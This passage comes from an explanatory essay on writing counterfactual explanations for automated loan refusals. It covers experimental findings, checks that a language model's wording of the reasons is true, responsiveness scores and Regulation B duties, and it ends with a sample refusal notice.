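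In an experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues, 252 people played loan applicants. Each saw counterfactuals either as single values or as ranges, presented as numbers, sentences or pictures, and answered twelve questions about what would get a loan. People who saw ranges understood the counterfactuals better and were more confident in their answers. The choice of numbers, sentences or pictures changed how quickly people answered but had no significant effect on how well they understood.

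That last result weakens the case for using a language model here. If sentences are no easier to understand than a plain set of numbers, a fixed template will serve most loan applicants as well as fluent prose, without the risk of invented details. A language model may still be useful for translating the letter or answering questions about it. However, the participants were not real applicants, and people who understand an explanation may still be unable to act on it.

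### Checking the wording

The most effective remedy that Arunkumar V tested on written rules was to give the model every computed reason. The lender should therefore give the model those reasons and the computed change, tell it to add no others, and have a program insert the figures.

A small change in wording can still turn a correct result into a false explanation. Suppose the search finds that an applicant needs both two years of credit history and debt payments of at most $1,200. The model writes, "A longer credit history or lower debt payments would have led to an approval." A check that only lists the factors mentioned will pass this sentence, because it mentions both. But "or" implies that either change is enough, and the lender would still refuse her if she made only one.

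The lender should therefore extract each change that, according to the letter, would lead to approval, apply it to her original record and re-run the decision. "A or B" requires two runs, and both must end in approval. For "at least $3,750", the lender should test $3,750 and some higher incomes. It should also look for advice that no run supports, such as a suggestion to open a savings account, and for "we will approve you" where it can only say "we would have approved you". The program or model that extracts the changes can make mistakes too, so a person should read a sample of the letters.

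### When a stated reason offers no way forward

A lender may comply with the law by listing the factors that contributed most to a refusal. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025) showed that these lists can highlight factors whose change would not improve the outcome, and that applicants can receive them even when they have no way to reverse the refusal. The paper proposes scoring each factor by its responsiveness, the probability that the person can get the desired decision by changing that factor.

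At the lender with the 10-point start, bankruptcy and work history would each have a responsiveness of zero, and only income would score higher. These scores correct the misleading notice. But changing factors together can help even when each one scores low. For an applicant with both a short credit history and high debt payments, every factor has a responsiveness of zero when changed alone, but changing two together would get her the loan.

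If no combination of changes would help, the letter should say so before the applicant spends money trying. The lender must still give its reasons. Under Regulation B, for example, a lender that automatically refuses an applicant because she is a minor must tell her so, even though she can't change her age. It can add the date when she will be old enough to apply. If the reason is a bankruptcy that counts for a limited time, the lender can give the date when the bankruptcy stops counting, along with anything else that would still lead to a refusal then.

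How firmly the lender can say that no change would have led to an approval depends on how it searched. If it uses written rules and has checked them completely, it can write, "No change that you could make would have led to an approval under our current rules." If it has only partially searched a language model's decisions, it can write only that it tested certain changes and that none of them led to an approval. In either case, it should not add general advice such as "improve your finances", which implies that doing so would help.

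The lender may also have refused the applicant because of a mistake. The letter should list the facts the lender used, so that she can correct any errors, and tell her how to ask a person to review the decision. These may be the only useful steps she can take.

### A model notice

The notice below is for the applicant whose credit history is too short and whose debt payments are too high for her income. Because its two written rules are exact, the lender can state the limits without testing records one by one. If a language model had made the decision, the lender would have to report its test results, for example that the model approved the altered application in all 25 runs.

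Like the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose, the paragraph on reapplying states when the advice stops being valid. A US lender would also include the standard notice on credit discrimination and, if it used a credit report, the disclosures that a separate law requires.

> We have refused your loan application of December 1, 2026. An automated system made this decision by applying our lending rules, and your application did not meet two of them. You have 1 year of credit history, and we require at least 2 years. You pay $1,500 a month towards debts from an income of $3,000, which is 50%, and our limit is 40%. **Meeting only one of these requirements would not have changed our decision.** If you had had at least 2 years of credit history, we would have approved the same application with debt payments of $1,200 a month or less, or with an income of $3,750 a month or more.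 You could also combine a smaller cut in payments with a smaller rise in income to reach the 40% limit. If you reapply, we will use your figures and our rules on that date. Any new debt, including a student loan, will raise the income you need. Our rules may also have changed, so we suggest checking them before you make a major decision. We used only your credit history, income and debt payments. If any of these figures is wrong, or if you want a member of our staff to review the decision, you can call or write to us at the address above.
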